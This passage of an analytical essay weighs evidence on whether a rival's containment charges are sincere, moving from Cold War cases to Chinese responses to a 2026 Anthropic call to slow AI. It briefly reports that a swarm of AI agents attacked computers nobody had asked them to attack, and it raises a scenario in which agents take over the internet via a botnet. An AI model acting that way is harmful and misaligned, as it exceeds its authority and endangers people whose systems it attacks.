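| Public Soviet statements | The Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which monitored foreign media for the American government |
| Costly public acts by the Soviet Union | Reports in the *New York Times*, which the researchers coded by hand |
| American beliefs about Soviet resolve | White House documents |

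The researchers had too many documents to read them all closely, so they used supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have classified and then classifies the rest. This gave them a weekly measure of each kind of statement and of what the White House believed.

Acts changed the White House's view far more than words did, and private words changed it more than public ones. In an account for the Midwest Political Science Association, Min notes that most research on costly signals would predict a different order, with public statements first, public acts second and private statements last. He and Katagiri argue that governments make so many public statements, for so many audiences, that foreign officials cannot keep up with them, while private messages are rarer, more precise and meant for one recipient.

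*Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) models a crisis in which both governments have a home audience. It shows that a private threat can be as compelling as a public one, even though it is less credible, because a government that gives way to it avoids public embarrassment. A private complaint about a restraint proposal may therefore win a concession because it is easy to satisfy quietly, whether or not the fear behind it is real.

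The Berlin findings are only a partial guide to containment charges because they concern resolve, which is different from fear. East Germany sealed the border in August 1961 because its people were leaving in large numbers. An American who asked only how determined Moscow was would have read the wall as a sign of firmness and missed Moscow's worry about losing East Germany.

White House papers also show which claims persuaded Washington, but those claims may not have been true. If a Soviet bluff in a private conversation alarmed Kennedy's advisers, it would count in favour of private statements in this study. Checking whether the advisers were right would require Soviet records of what Khrushchev was prepared to do.

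The sources may also have been biased in favour of private statements. American diplomats recorded what Soviet officials told them and had little reason to cable home small talk, while the monitors translated speeches in bulk, so some of the clarity of private statements may have come from the diplomats' sorting. A program also probably misreads a speech aimed at several audiences more often than a message to one ambassador, and random errors in measuring a cause usually make its effect look smaller than it is. Neither problem seems likely to explain why acts came first. But the newspaper record of acts omits whatever Moscow managed to hide, and hidden precautions are among the best evidence of fear.

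A bargaining state can also use these results by complaining in private, if that is where officials in the leading state listen hardest. Min adds that talks begun at a higher level are less likely to stay truly private, so a head of government's charge at a summit deserves some of the discount that analysts apply to speeches.

### What leaders notice and what agencies count

Leaders and intelligence agencies also rely on different evidence when they judge a rival's long-term intentions. Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, compared their judgements in three periods: Britain facing Nazi Germany, the Carter administration facing the Soviet Union, and the second Reagan administration facing Gorbachev. She tested whether observers infer intentions from military strength or from costly behaviour such as invading a country or signing an arms treaty. The records fitted a third explanation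 better, which she calls selective attention. Leaders notice what their existing beliefs and personal experience make vivid, while agencies notice what they have learned to measure.

Carter's advisers read the same Soviet acts in opposite ways. In 1978 Soviet and Cuban forces helped Ethiopia expel a Somali army. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, thought this was part of a larger design, while Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought Moscow was exploiting an opportunity. In 1979 a report of a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba caused panic in Washington until officials realised it had been there since 1962. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter said the invasion had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more than anything else since he took office. Vance still thought the motive was mainly defensive.

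Yarhi-Milo attributes Carter's reaction to the invasion of Afghanistan partly to his meeting with Brezhnev in Vienna six months earlier. Carter had told Congress on his return that the two had "developed a better sense of each other as leaders and as men". He took the invasion, and Brezhnev's claim that the Afghan government had invited the troops, as a personal betrayal. Yarhi-Milo does not ask which of the Americans was right, because she would first have to establish what Soviet leaders believed their own intentions were.

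Soviet papers that became available in the 1990s give some support to Vance. They show senior Soviet leaders worrying that the Afghan leader, Hafizullah Amin, would turn to the Americans. If Vance was right, the Vienna meeting first led Carter to trust Brezhnev more than he had grounds to, and his disappointment then led him to mistake a brutal invasion driven by fear for the start of a wider expansion.

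*The Personal Touch* (Hall and Yarhi-Milo, 2012) examines why leaders rely on personal impressions. The theory of costly signals implies that leaders should give no weight to a warm manner, because it is easy to fake, yet they often treat their own reading of a counterpart as evidence of his sincerity. After first meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed a man who would keep his word. Six months later, German troops occupied Prague.

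Reagan's impression of Gorbachev served him better. They met at four summits between 1985 and 1988, and Reagan came to call Gorbachev a friend. In September 1987 Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, trusted a private assurance from the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan within a year. Gorbachev announced the withdrawal in February 1988, and the last troops left in February 1989, a few months later than Shevardnadze had promised.

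Reagan relied on more than his warm relations with Gorbachev. He privately gave Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and some of them began to receive exit permits. Granting the permits required little of Moscow, but it let Reagan compare what Gorbachev had implied in private with what his government then did. Chamberlain had asked for nothing comparable before he accepted Hitler's word. A personal impression is probably a better reason to ask for something small and checkable than to concede something large.

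Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, met the Soviet leaders less often and never changed his mind. He wrote in 1990 that neither the missile treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that Moscow had given up its aggressive designs. Starting from suspicion is not in itself an error. But an official who gives a rival a 5 per cent chance of being benign, and sees evidence ten times as probable from a benign state, should raise that chance to about 34 per cent. If he stays at 5 per cent, he has treated the evidence as equally probable whether or not the rival is benign, and he should be able to explain why.

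Yarhi-Milo told Debenedetti (2016), in *Q&A*, that leaders "are affected by their own intuition", which sometimes matters more than intelligence reports. The reports are biased too. In the late 1970s American agencies disagreed about whether Moscow was expansionist or merely opportunistic, but all of them based their arguments on Soviet military strength and hardly mentioned other costly acts. Agencies that thought Soviet forces were stronger thought Soviet aims were more aggressive. In the 1980s the agencies overestimated Soviet strategic forces and defence spending, and so overstated Soviet hostility.

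Counting weapons is a particularly poor way to detect fear, since ambitious states arm themselves too. The habit of counting them may help explain why the 1984 estimates relied so heavily on how many Soviet units had gone on alert. An analyst who reports to a leader needs to allow for both this habit and the leader's tendency to favor memorable evidence. She can present a dry but informative fact, such as a change in a submarine's firing deadline, alongside the impressions from the last summit.

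### Private records and public language

Historians expected the Soviet archives to settle what Soviet leaders had really thought. Vojtech Mastny remarked in *The Cold War and Soviet Insecurity* (1996) that the biggest surprise in the archives was that there was none. Mark Kramer, in *Ideology and the Cold War* (1999), and John Lewis Gaddis, in *We Now Know* (1997), used files opened after 1991 and found that Soviet leaders often spoke among themselves much as they did in public.

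This finding rules out a crude version of the propaganda explanation, in which Soviet leaders did not believe their own newspapers, though it does not show that every charge was sincere. The private papers on the Marshall Plan closely match the public accusations. But the cables of 1946 are mostly about presentation, and in 1983 Soviet leaders denounced American missile defence more urgently than they studied it. Private and public statements match best on the general view that capitalist states were hostile and would use their wealth and weapons to weaken the Soviet Union. A leader could sincerely hold that view and still exaggerate the danger of one proposal.

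Both belief and conformity would produce matching language. Soviet officials had learned the vocabulary as young party members, and after the purges they knew the risk of departing from it. An official in that position would write about imperialist encirclement whether or not he feared it.

Leaders' decisions help to show whether they believed the language they used or only repeated it out of habit. If it was only habit, they should have ignored it when following it would hurt them. Stalin's refusal of American money in 1947 looks like belief, because a patient bargainer would have kept his delegation at the Paris talks. Gorbachev's decision in 1987 to separate intermediate-range missiles from the dispute over missile defence suggests the opposite, at least for the part of the objection he dropped.

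A second difficulty is that officials may write to please a superior. The Novikov telegram of 1946 is an example, since the minister who received it had apparently shaped it. Suppose an official would send an alarmed report with probability 0.9 if his leaders were frightened, and 0.7 if they were not but regarded alarm as a sign of loyalty. An alarmed report is then only about 1.3 times as probable if the leaders were frightened as if they were not. A calm report has a probability of 0.1 if they were frightened and 0.3 if they were not, so it is three times as probable if they were not. An analyst with a hundred warnings and two calm reports should therefore read the calm reports first.

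The analyst should also ask who was safe enough to disagree. Calm advice from a protected scientist is weaker evidence than calm advice from an ambassador who might be recalled for it. Records of a leader talking to his equals are better evidence than reports his subordinates sent him, though even the leader may be performing, as Gorbachev perhaps was before Reykjavik.

A rival may intend a private message to be overheard. Governments have long assumed that others read some of their cables and listen in some of their embassies, so an official can say things for the listeners to hear. Suppose an analyst has a secret cable that expresses fear of a proposal. If the sender thought the channel was secure, the analyst estimates a 0.60 probability that a frightened state would send such a cable and a 0.15 probability that a state seeking leverage would, which makes the frightened state four times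 as likely to send it. If the sender expected her to read it, a state seeking leverage would have been just as likely to send it, at 0.60, and the cable would not help her tell the two apart.

| Chance that the sender expected interception | Probability of the cable under leverage | Likelihood ratio, fear to leverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.150 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.195 | 3.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.285 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 1.0 |

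Even a one-in-ten chance that a message was staged removes about a quarter of its force as evidence. The contents can help an analyst estimate that chance. A sender who expects a rival to read a cable will avoid putting anything valuable in it, so a cable that reveals the names of agents or the weakness of a defence alongside the complaint is less likely to be staged. A complaint that arrives alone, well phrased and just before a negotiating round deserves more suspicion.

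The surviving files also depend on what later governments chose to release. A Russian archivist in the 1990s had some reason to prefer papers that made Soviet policy look defensive. The most important decisions may never have been written down.

### Rosato's case that intentions stay hidden

In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, Sebastian Rosato (2014/15) argues that better evidence would not solve the problem. The few people who know a state's intentions have reasons to conceal or misstate them, so their statements, public or private, are weak evidence. Outsiders must therefore infer intentions from the kind of state or from its behavior, and he considers neither reliable. Peaceful and aggressive states can both sign treaties, join international institutions and build weapons they call defensive. Rosato concludes that great powers cannot be confident of each other's present intentions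 and can be even less sure of future ones, because leaders and circumstances change.

His argument is about intentions, while a containment charge is about fear, but it is just as hard to tell whether a state is afraid or merely calculating.

Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen replied in the same journal a year later. Glaser and Kydd, who both model states as updating their beliefs, think Rosato asks for too much confidence. They argue that a state can learn from a rival's conduct without becoming nearly certain, and can choose a policy based on probabilities. Haas and Owen defend ideology and domestic institutions as evidence. Haas's earlier work, as Yarhi-Milo quotes it, found that most American leaders did not believe in Gorbachev's liberalism until he proposed major democratic institutions, and that greater tolerance alone had not convinced them. Reagan and his secretary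 of state changed their minds in the spring of 1988, when Moscow began to leave Afghanistan and Gorbachev proposed contested elections and term limits.

The end of the Cold War supports both sides. Later events confirmed what Reagan and Shultz had concluded, so a state can sometimes judge a rival's intentions correctly. But Weinberger had the same evidence and did not change his mind, and the American defence establishment did not treat Soviet military power as reduced until late 1989, after Soviet forces had begun to leave. Gorbachev also went much further than most leaders would. If it takes reforms on that scale to convince a rival, Rosato is right about most states most of the time.

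The main question is how much confidence a decision needs. Suppose an analyst starts with a 0.40 probability that a rival's fear is real, or odds of two to three. To reach 0.95, or odds of 19 to one, she needs combined evidence that is 28.5 times as probable under fear as under the alternatives. Three independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of four, would be more than enough, with a combined ratio of 64. But evidence about one government is seldom independent. If the second and third pieces partly repeat the first, and so have ratios of only two and 1.5, the combined ratio is 12 and her probability rises to only 0.89.

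Rosato would say a probability of 0.89 falls short of confidence, and he would have a point if the leading state were about to give up something it could never recover. For a smaller decision, 0.89 is far more than enough, since a government may sensibly reassure a rival even if it thinks the rival is probably not afraid. Glaser and Kydd are therefore right about most routine diplomacy. Rosato's scepticism matters more for permanent commitments, particularly because the leaders who hold a belief can be replaced. If they have an 8 per cent chance of losing power each year, the chance that they still govern after ten years is about 43 per cent. An analyst who is sure of today's leaders still knows little about their successors, and a restraint agreement may have to work under those successors.

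People who cite Rosato's argument against containment charges tend to overlook that it also applies to the trailing state. If great powers cannot know each other's intentions, the trailing state cannot confirm that a restraint proposal is well meant, and suspicion is a reasonable response even to an honest offer. Yarhi-Milo quotes the realist John Mearsheimer's view that states in such a world must "assume the worst" about one another. On that view, sincere fear should be common, and an analyst should start with a probability of sincere fear above 0.40.

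The theory that trailing states fear containment should only slightly raise an analyst's estimate that a charge is sincere, because trailing states do not all react with fear. Britain was far behind the United States in nuclear weapons in 1963 and helped to negotiate the test ban. France, another American ally, refused to sign but did not charge that the treaty was a plot against it. Friendship, interest and domestic politics evidently affect how a state reads a proposal. A theory that predicts fear in every case cannot help an analyst tell which charges are sincere.

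### Ranking the evidence

In February 1978 Brzezinski gave Carter a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant, but he classified each act by how it looked to someone who already suspected Moscow. A more useful table lists what an analyst should expect to see if the trailing state is afraid, if it wants leverage, and if its leaders are speaking to people at home.

The ranking below starts with the evidence that best distinguishes fear from the other explanations. It differs from a ranking by influence on Washington over Berlin, because the Berlin study measured resolve. Records of a decision would come first if analysts could see them in time. The choice between offers ranks high partly because analysts can see it during the negotiation.

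An analyst should not simply add up the rows, because several of them may reflect one decision.

| Evidence | If the state is afraid | If it wants leverage | If it is speaking to a home audience | How easily faked | When an analyst can get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly precautions that the state hides | Likely, and aimed at the harm it describes | Unlikely, since nobody sees them | Unlikely, since the public cannot see them | Hard, unless the state expects discovery | Sometimes at the time, through satellites or agents; often decades later |
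| Records of leaders making the decision | They discuss the harm and accept losses to avoid it | They discuss what the complaint could win | They discuss rivals, the party or the newspapers | Hard, though participants may perform for one another | Usually decades later, if at all |
| A choice between reassurance and an unrelated benefit | Takes reassurance, unless it distrusts the offer | Takes the benefit | Takes whichever looks better at home | Moderately hard, since a bluffer must give up something it wants | At the time, if the leading state makes the offer |
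| The objection's history as terms and power change | Fades when the feared clause goes or the gap closes | Fades when complaining stops paying | Fades when politics at home change | Hard to keep up for years | Years later |
| Private complaints to the leading state | Specific, and stable from one meeting to the next | Specific, with a price attached | Softer than in public, or absent | Easy | At the time |
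| Internal reports by subordinates | Alarmed | Alarmed, if superiors reward alarm | Alarmed, if superiors reward alarm | Easy for a minister to order | Decades later, or earlier through a spy |
| Open military build-ups and other visible acts | Likely | Likely, if they add pressure | Possible, as a show of strength | Costly to stage, but they fit several motives | At the time |
| A leader's impression of a counterpart | He seems worried | He may seem just as worried | He may seem relaxed in private | Easy for a practised politician | At once |
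| The public charge itself | Likely | Likely | Likely, and loudest in the home language | Free | At once |

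## What does the evidence say about China's objections to American calls to slow AI?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, published an essay asking the industry to slow down. Over the next few days Chinese officials, state newspapers and scholars appeared to denounce it. Almost everything they said was public, which makes it weak evidence of their motives. They were complaining about different things, so it helps to sort the complaints by target before judging whether they were sincere.

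### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also recently attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

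He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, not to stop training models, and he set out three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible". According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, the third step has four levels, rising from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

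Amodei also asked Washington to hold China back. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes his call to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted to crack down on smuggling and on remote use of data centres abroad, and to stop unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of another developer's model. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily Online, 2026) quotes his hope that such measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". The New Indian Express counted three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing data about AI incidents with Beijing.

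Amodei speaks for a company, and the American government rejected the slowdown almost at once. President Trump said on 13 September that "whoever wins AI, wins", and the next day, as Mint reports, he told the head of the chipmaker Nvidia that the fear of AI was a "hoax". So Chinese officials who objected to the slowdown were objecting to something Washington had refused to do, whereas objections to chip controls concerned existing American policy.

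### Who answered what

| September 2026 | Speaker | What prompted the statement | What the speaker attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Commerce Ministry spokesperson | An American advisory on distillation | The advisory, and an American "monopoly" of computing power |
| 12 | Chen Yixin, minister of state security | No named proposal | Limits on other countries' access to technology, and foreign use of AI for hacking and spying |
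| 13 | Global Times editorial | Amodei's essay | The measures against China, with the slowdown as their disguise |
| 14 | Guo Jiakun, Foreign Ministry spokesman | A question about slowing AI and about the danger of a Chinese lead | "Fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" |
| 16 | Experts quoted in the Global Times | The whole American debate | The slowdown itself, and also the refusal to slow down |

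Stan wrote that China's Ministry of Commerce called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". But the ministry had used almost the same words three days before the essay appeared, in *商务部新闻发言人就美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告答记者问* (2026). There, a spokesperson answered a question about an advisory that three American security agencies issued on 8 September, accusing Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. The spokesperson replied that distillation was normal practice, that American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and that some American firms' user agreements unfairly shut out whole regions. Stan's article probably took the quotation from this earlier statement and wrongly presented it as a response to the essay.

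Something similar may have happened to Chen. His article appeared in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine under China's internet regulator, on the same weekend as Amodei's essay. The Insider, a Russian outlet summarising the Washington Post, presents it as linking the slowdown to American export controls. But in the passage it quotes, Chen accuses certain countries of using national security as an excuse to restrict others' access to advanced technology, and does not mention a slowdown. He was probably not replying to Amodei, since a minister's article usually takes more than a day to write and approve.

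Guo was answering a question about Amodei. The question combined the calls for a slowdown with the warning that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, and "fearmongering" fits the warning better. He also said that AI affects the well-being of all humanity and that countries should develop it in an "open and inclusive" way, according to NDTV Profit. He does not mention chips in any of the reports, or say whether a slower pace would be good or bad.

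The containment charge came from the Global Times, a state-controlled tabloid. Its editorial of 13 September called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Three days later the paper published *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), which quoted Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, as saying that American companies wanted a slowdown because Chinese models were improving fast. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said.

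Chinese government spokespeople objected to technology restrictions and hostile language, while the objection to slowing AI came from commentators. The Global Times is very unlikely to have printed an attack its owners disliked, but it can publish claims that a ministry may not want to be held to ten days before a summit.

### How much of the charge is true?

Whether a slowdown would hold China back depends on who slows and on what happens to chips. In this hypothetical example, the leading state's best models score 100 on some scale and gain 20 points a year. The trailing state's score 95 and gain 22 points a year, so they would catch up in two and a half years. The table shows the scores after three years.

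| Arrangement | Leading state | Trailing state | Position of the trailing state |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 160 | 161 | 1 ahead |
| Only the leading state slows, to 10 points a year | 130 | 161 | 31 ahead |
| Both slow to 10 points a year | 130 | 125 | 5 behind |
| The leading state slows to 10, and tighter chip controls hold the trailing state to 5 | 130 | 110 | 20 behind |

Amodei's second step, a slowdown by companies in democratic countries, would by itself produce something like the second arrangement, which would benefit China. The Standard's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* reports that he told CBS the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries didn't slow down as well. His chip measures were meant to prevent that. If they worked as he hoped, they would produce something like the fourth arrangement, so the containment charge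 is accurate about them.

The third arrangement, an equal slowdown, is less clear. The trailing state stays only five points behind, but at 10 points a year it would need six months to gain five points, compared with under three months at its old pace. It also loses its chance to overtake. A government that expected to catch up soon could sincerely resent such an offer, even from a sponsor it trusted.

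How much China had to lose from a slowdown depends on the real size of its gap with the United States. Qi cites the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, which puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. If that figure is a good guide, an equal slowdown would leave China close behind, and the fear of permanent inferiority is hard to square with the boast of a small gap. But test scores may understate the gap. China is still behind in making chips, and with fewer chips it may find it harder to keep up as models need more computing power.

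The editorial was wrong to say that Amodei wanted to exclude China from AI governance, since his third step was meant to include it. It was also wrong to attribute the slowdown to Washington. Qi's experts dealt with this problem by arguing that both the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused were trying to contain China. If both positions count as containment, nothing Americans say about pace could be evidence against the theory, just as no friendly act could be evidence against Zhou Enlai's view of imperialism in 1963.

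In 1963 Kennedy mostly discussed his wish to stop the Chinese bomb in secret meetings. Amodei published his aim of widening the American lead in an essay, so Chinese leaders could believe the charge of containment without relying on spies or ideology. Americans made a similar charge. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. Chinese leaders therefore quite likely believe their charge sincerely, at least about the chip measures. The essay also made the charge easier to use, because a government seeking concessions could quote it as readily as a frightened one.

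### What Beijing has paid for

NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Beijing has avoided chips Trump was willing to sell it, including Nvidia's H200, in order to develop its own industry. That sacrifice might be a sign of fear. Trump kept the controls on the most advanced chips and on chipmaking equipment, and Xi Jinping is spending heavily to make China self-sufficient in every part of AI technology.

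Refusing Nvidia's H200 chips hurts China in the short run, since Chinese companies want American computing power enough to rent it remotely in South-East Asia. A government that feared Washington would one day cut off supplies might accept that loss. So might one that simply wanted a strong chip industry, and Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, has already bid to build data centres in Egypt. If a government afraid of dependence would refuse the chips with probability 0.6, and a merely ambitious one with probability 0.4, the refusal is only 1.5 times as probable under fear as under ambition.

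The refusal weakens one version of the leverage explanation. If Beijing had been complaining of containment to get more chips like the H200, it would have bought the ones on offer. But it could still have been holding out for the most advanced chips, or for chipmaking equipment, which would help it more in the long run.

China's drive for self-sufficiency began long before Amodei wrote his essay, so it is some evidence that China fears chip controls but not that it fears a slowdown. If China feared a slowdown, its laboratories might rush to finish their largest training runs before an agreement took effect, or hide some of their computing capacity from any future count.

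China's domestic AI rules are another possible clue. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue that Chinese policy has moved in cycles since 2017. The leadership relaxes regulation and uses AI to support growth when it feels technologically vulnerable, then reasserts ideological control when it feels strong. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Beijing gave its companies room to catch up. The leaders' confidence returned in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the American frontier.

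If this pattern holds, China's domestic AI rules are a rough measure of how far behind its leaders feel. The rules are useful evidence because officials write them to govern Chinese companies, with little thought of impressing Americans. But Singer and Sheehan warn that since 2025 technological confidence has risen while the economy has struggled, so the two drivers have pushed policy in opposite directions. Lenient rules in 2026 could mean that the leaders fear falling behind or only that they want growth.

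China's cyberspace regulator has also updated its AI safety framework. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Mint, the regulator warns that AI could make cyberattacks easier to scale and stresses the need to monitor whether the technology moves beyond human control. Beijing is not indifferent to the danger Amodei described. But a framework can be a statement of intentions, and a Chinese model that the regulator had held back for safety reasons would be stronger evidence of concern.

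### The same complaint in Chinese and English

China made much the same charge about chips sixteen months before Amodei's essay. In May 2025 the American Commerce Department warned companies against using Huawei's Ascend chips. *Anger over Ascend guidance and "AI containment"* (Bishop, 2025) translates the Chinese Commerce Ministry's reply, which accused Washington of abusing export controls "to contain and suppress China". In the same week a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security published an article in Chinese on what its title called America's AI containment of China. The title's word for containment, *eya*, combines containing and suppressing. The Commerce Ministry used the same word in September 2026 when it warned Washington not to act against Chinese AI companies.

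Official vocabulary that stays the same for sixteen months may reflect conviction or habit, as with China's talk of bound hands and feet in 1963. But Beijing's charge of containment does not depend on a call to slow AI. In 2025, when there was no prominent call to slow down, Beijing described new American chip restrictions as containment. In 2026 Amodei proposed both a slowdown and restrictions, and the official complaints were again about restrictions.

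Chen's article is the most useful for comparing audiences, because he wrote it in Chinese for a magazine that officials read. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports that he warned them about foreign AI. He cited American models, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and wrote that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software vulnerabilities at scale and carry out complex hacking. He saw risks to China's infrastructure and to its "political, institutional, and ideological security". He did not tell officials that China was about to fall permanently behind.

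Anyone who believed this should have welcomed a slowdown in American laboratories, but none of the Chinese officials in these reports did. They may have doubted that it would happen, as Ma did, or not wanted to endorse an American plan in public. Chen also had an institutional motive, because a security ministry gains money and authority when its government feels threatened. The KGB may have gained in the same way from its watch for a surprise attack in the 1980s.

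Some Chinese people who do not speak for the state share the distrust. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote a personal blog post that went viral. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of it. Liu feared a future in which a few companies control the best AI and everyone else has only weak versions, and he asked readers to guess which future they would get "if Anthropic controlled the world's most advanced AI forever". He also regretted the race. He expected AI to match his specialised programming within a year, and said that if he slowed his work, other companies would end his career anyway.

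Liu has no say in Chinese policy, and he cut one passage short because he worried about censors. But his post is more candid than most, since it includes a gloomy account of his own prospects that official propaganda would not include. It suggests that some Chinese engineers would like everyone to slow down but do not want Anthropic to arrange it.

### Do Chinese experts think AI is that dangerous?

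China's leaders could also refuse a slowdown because they do not think the danger justifies one, a reason unrelated to containment. That doubt might also lead them to sincerely suspect containment, because people who find the stated reason for a proposal unconvincing will look for another.

Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on embodied AI at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, told the Global Times that technology companies gain from making AI seem more powerful and dangerous than it is. Liu argued that a company building a technology that civilisation depends on becomes "strategic infrastructure", with a higher valuation and more influence over policy. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed to the cheaper open-source Chinese models that compete with Anthropic. Both were speaking to a state newspaper that had chosen the theme, so their remarks are better evidence of which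 arguments were welcome than of what most Chinese specialists believe.

Work that Chinese scholars wrote before the dispute is better evidence, because they were not answering Amodei. In *China's AI Strategy*, an essay translated in October 2025, Di Dongsheng described the American pursuit of superhuman AI as something like a religious quest. He expected America's AI boom to end like the dot-com bubble and thought China was right to concentrate on practical uses. His worries about AI were mainly unemployment, inequality and social conflict. Someone with these views would see little reason to slow frontier AI development and might wonder about the Americans' real motives.

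Huang Ping, who teaches at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argued that China should aim for approximate parity instead of trying to crush its opponent (Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question* translates his argument). A government that followed his advice could accept an equal slowdown when it was nearly level with the United States, but would object strongly to any plan for a wider American lead. No evidence shows that Xi's advisers have adopted this goal.

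Others take the risk of losing control more seriously. An analysis published by Fudan University explains in some detail why Anthropic had earlier called for a global pause. Anthropic argued that once AI systems can develop their successors without people, models could improve faster than governments can respond. The analysis also notes that the public and the industry received the call less warmly than Anthropic had hoped. Even the Global Times cited the risk when it suited the newspaper, warning that shutting China out of AI innovation would increase the "risks of loss of control". But Mint, citing Bloomberg, reports that senior executives in China's AI industry have generally not called for slowing down as a safety measure.

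Beijing's view of how dangerous AI is may matter more than the number of chips it can buy. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk. Its four parameters are the gap between the players, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of the technology, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize. Depending on the values of these parameters, the model produces one of four situations: both sides pause; both race; both would rather pause but fear that the other will cheat; or the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up.

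Amodei assumes the last of these when he asks for chip controls. According to the newspaper, the laggard in the model stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting its chip supply does not have that effect. If so, Washington would gain more from persuading Chinese experts that the danger is real, and evidence about American incidents might do that better than an essay that also advocates a wider lead.

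### The talks

Beijing was preparing to discuss AI safety with Washington while its newspapers were attacking Amodei. According to sources cited in a Reuters report carried by The Standard, the two governments planned talks on frontier AI risks for mid-September, before Trump and Xi met on 24 September. The Commerce Ministry had said on 9 September that the two leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, and that China was willing to take part on the basis of equality and mutual benefit.

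After the summit, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (Express Tribune 2026, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*). Chinese officials may have avoided the American name because they did not want to endorse the idea of a race to superintelligence, or because they wanted the talks to cover access to technology as well as danger.

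The agreement on an incident channel shows that Beijing's complaints about containment did not stop it from cooperating where both governments stood to lose. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, the two governments' interests are closer on accidents than on chips. But the agreement is weak evidence about whether the complaints are sincere, because the channel commits neither side to slow down. A frightened government and a bargaining one would both want to know quickly if the other side's AI agents had escaped.

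The dialogue may eventually provide better evidence. If Chinese officials demand chips in return for progress on safety, that would suggest they are using their objections as leverage. If they keep asking how a limit would affect a country with fewer chips, that would suggest they worry about inferiority.

### The best case for each explanation

The evidence supports a sincere Chinese fear of American control over chips, but very little of it supports a fear that slowing down would itself lock China into second place. The charge of containment was accurate about chips, and Amodei had published his aim. Chinese officials had been making the same complaint since at least May 2025, when there was no AI summit to prepare for, and Beijing refused chips it could have bought. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says that both governments want to make sure the other cannot gain "a tech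 chokepoint over them", and American controls have given China good reason to fear one.

The Commerce Ministry's statement before the summit is structured like a bargain, offering dialogue but threatening countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext for acting against Chinese AI companies. NDTV reports that American lawmakers were then considering penalties for those companies, while the administration had so far not imposed sanctions. So Beijing had a specific concession to protect, and Washington could grant it by continuing to hold off. Guo's mild wording also fits bargaining, since it left room for an agreement ten days later. But this evidence is mostly about distillation. Beijing could not have expected much from Amodei, who had no chips or sanctions to trade, and China's control of rare earths gave it a much stronger means of pressure.

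China's objections may be aimed at an audience at home or in other countries. The Commerce Ministry said that the United States was keeping AI resources for a few companies and preventing other countries from sharing in them, and that distillation helps developing countries. Guo spoke of all humanity. Xi has called for a framework for AI governance among the countries of the Global South and presents China as a pioneer of open-source AI. Di had urged the government to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. Chinese officials have good commercial reasons to tell those countries that American companies want a monopoly, much as Zhou told the Kenyans in 1963 that the test ban bound their hands. At home the charge is probably safe to make, because Chinese respondents in survey experiments approved of vague threats that were never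 carried out.

The evidence that China's objections are aimed at third countries is stronger than the evidence that they are aimed at people in China. The English-language Global Times, which led the attack, is written for foreigners. A separate commentary from the paper circulated on the Chinese app WeChat, and Liu's post shows that hostility to Anthropic can spread in China without official help, but neither is evidence of a domestic campaign as large as the one against the test ban. The same Chinese official could fear American control of chips, use the complaint to head off sanctions, and repeat it to Egypt in the hope of selling data centres.

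### If Washington offered a slowdown without chip controls

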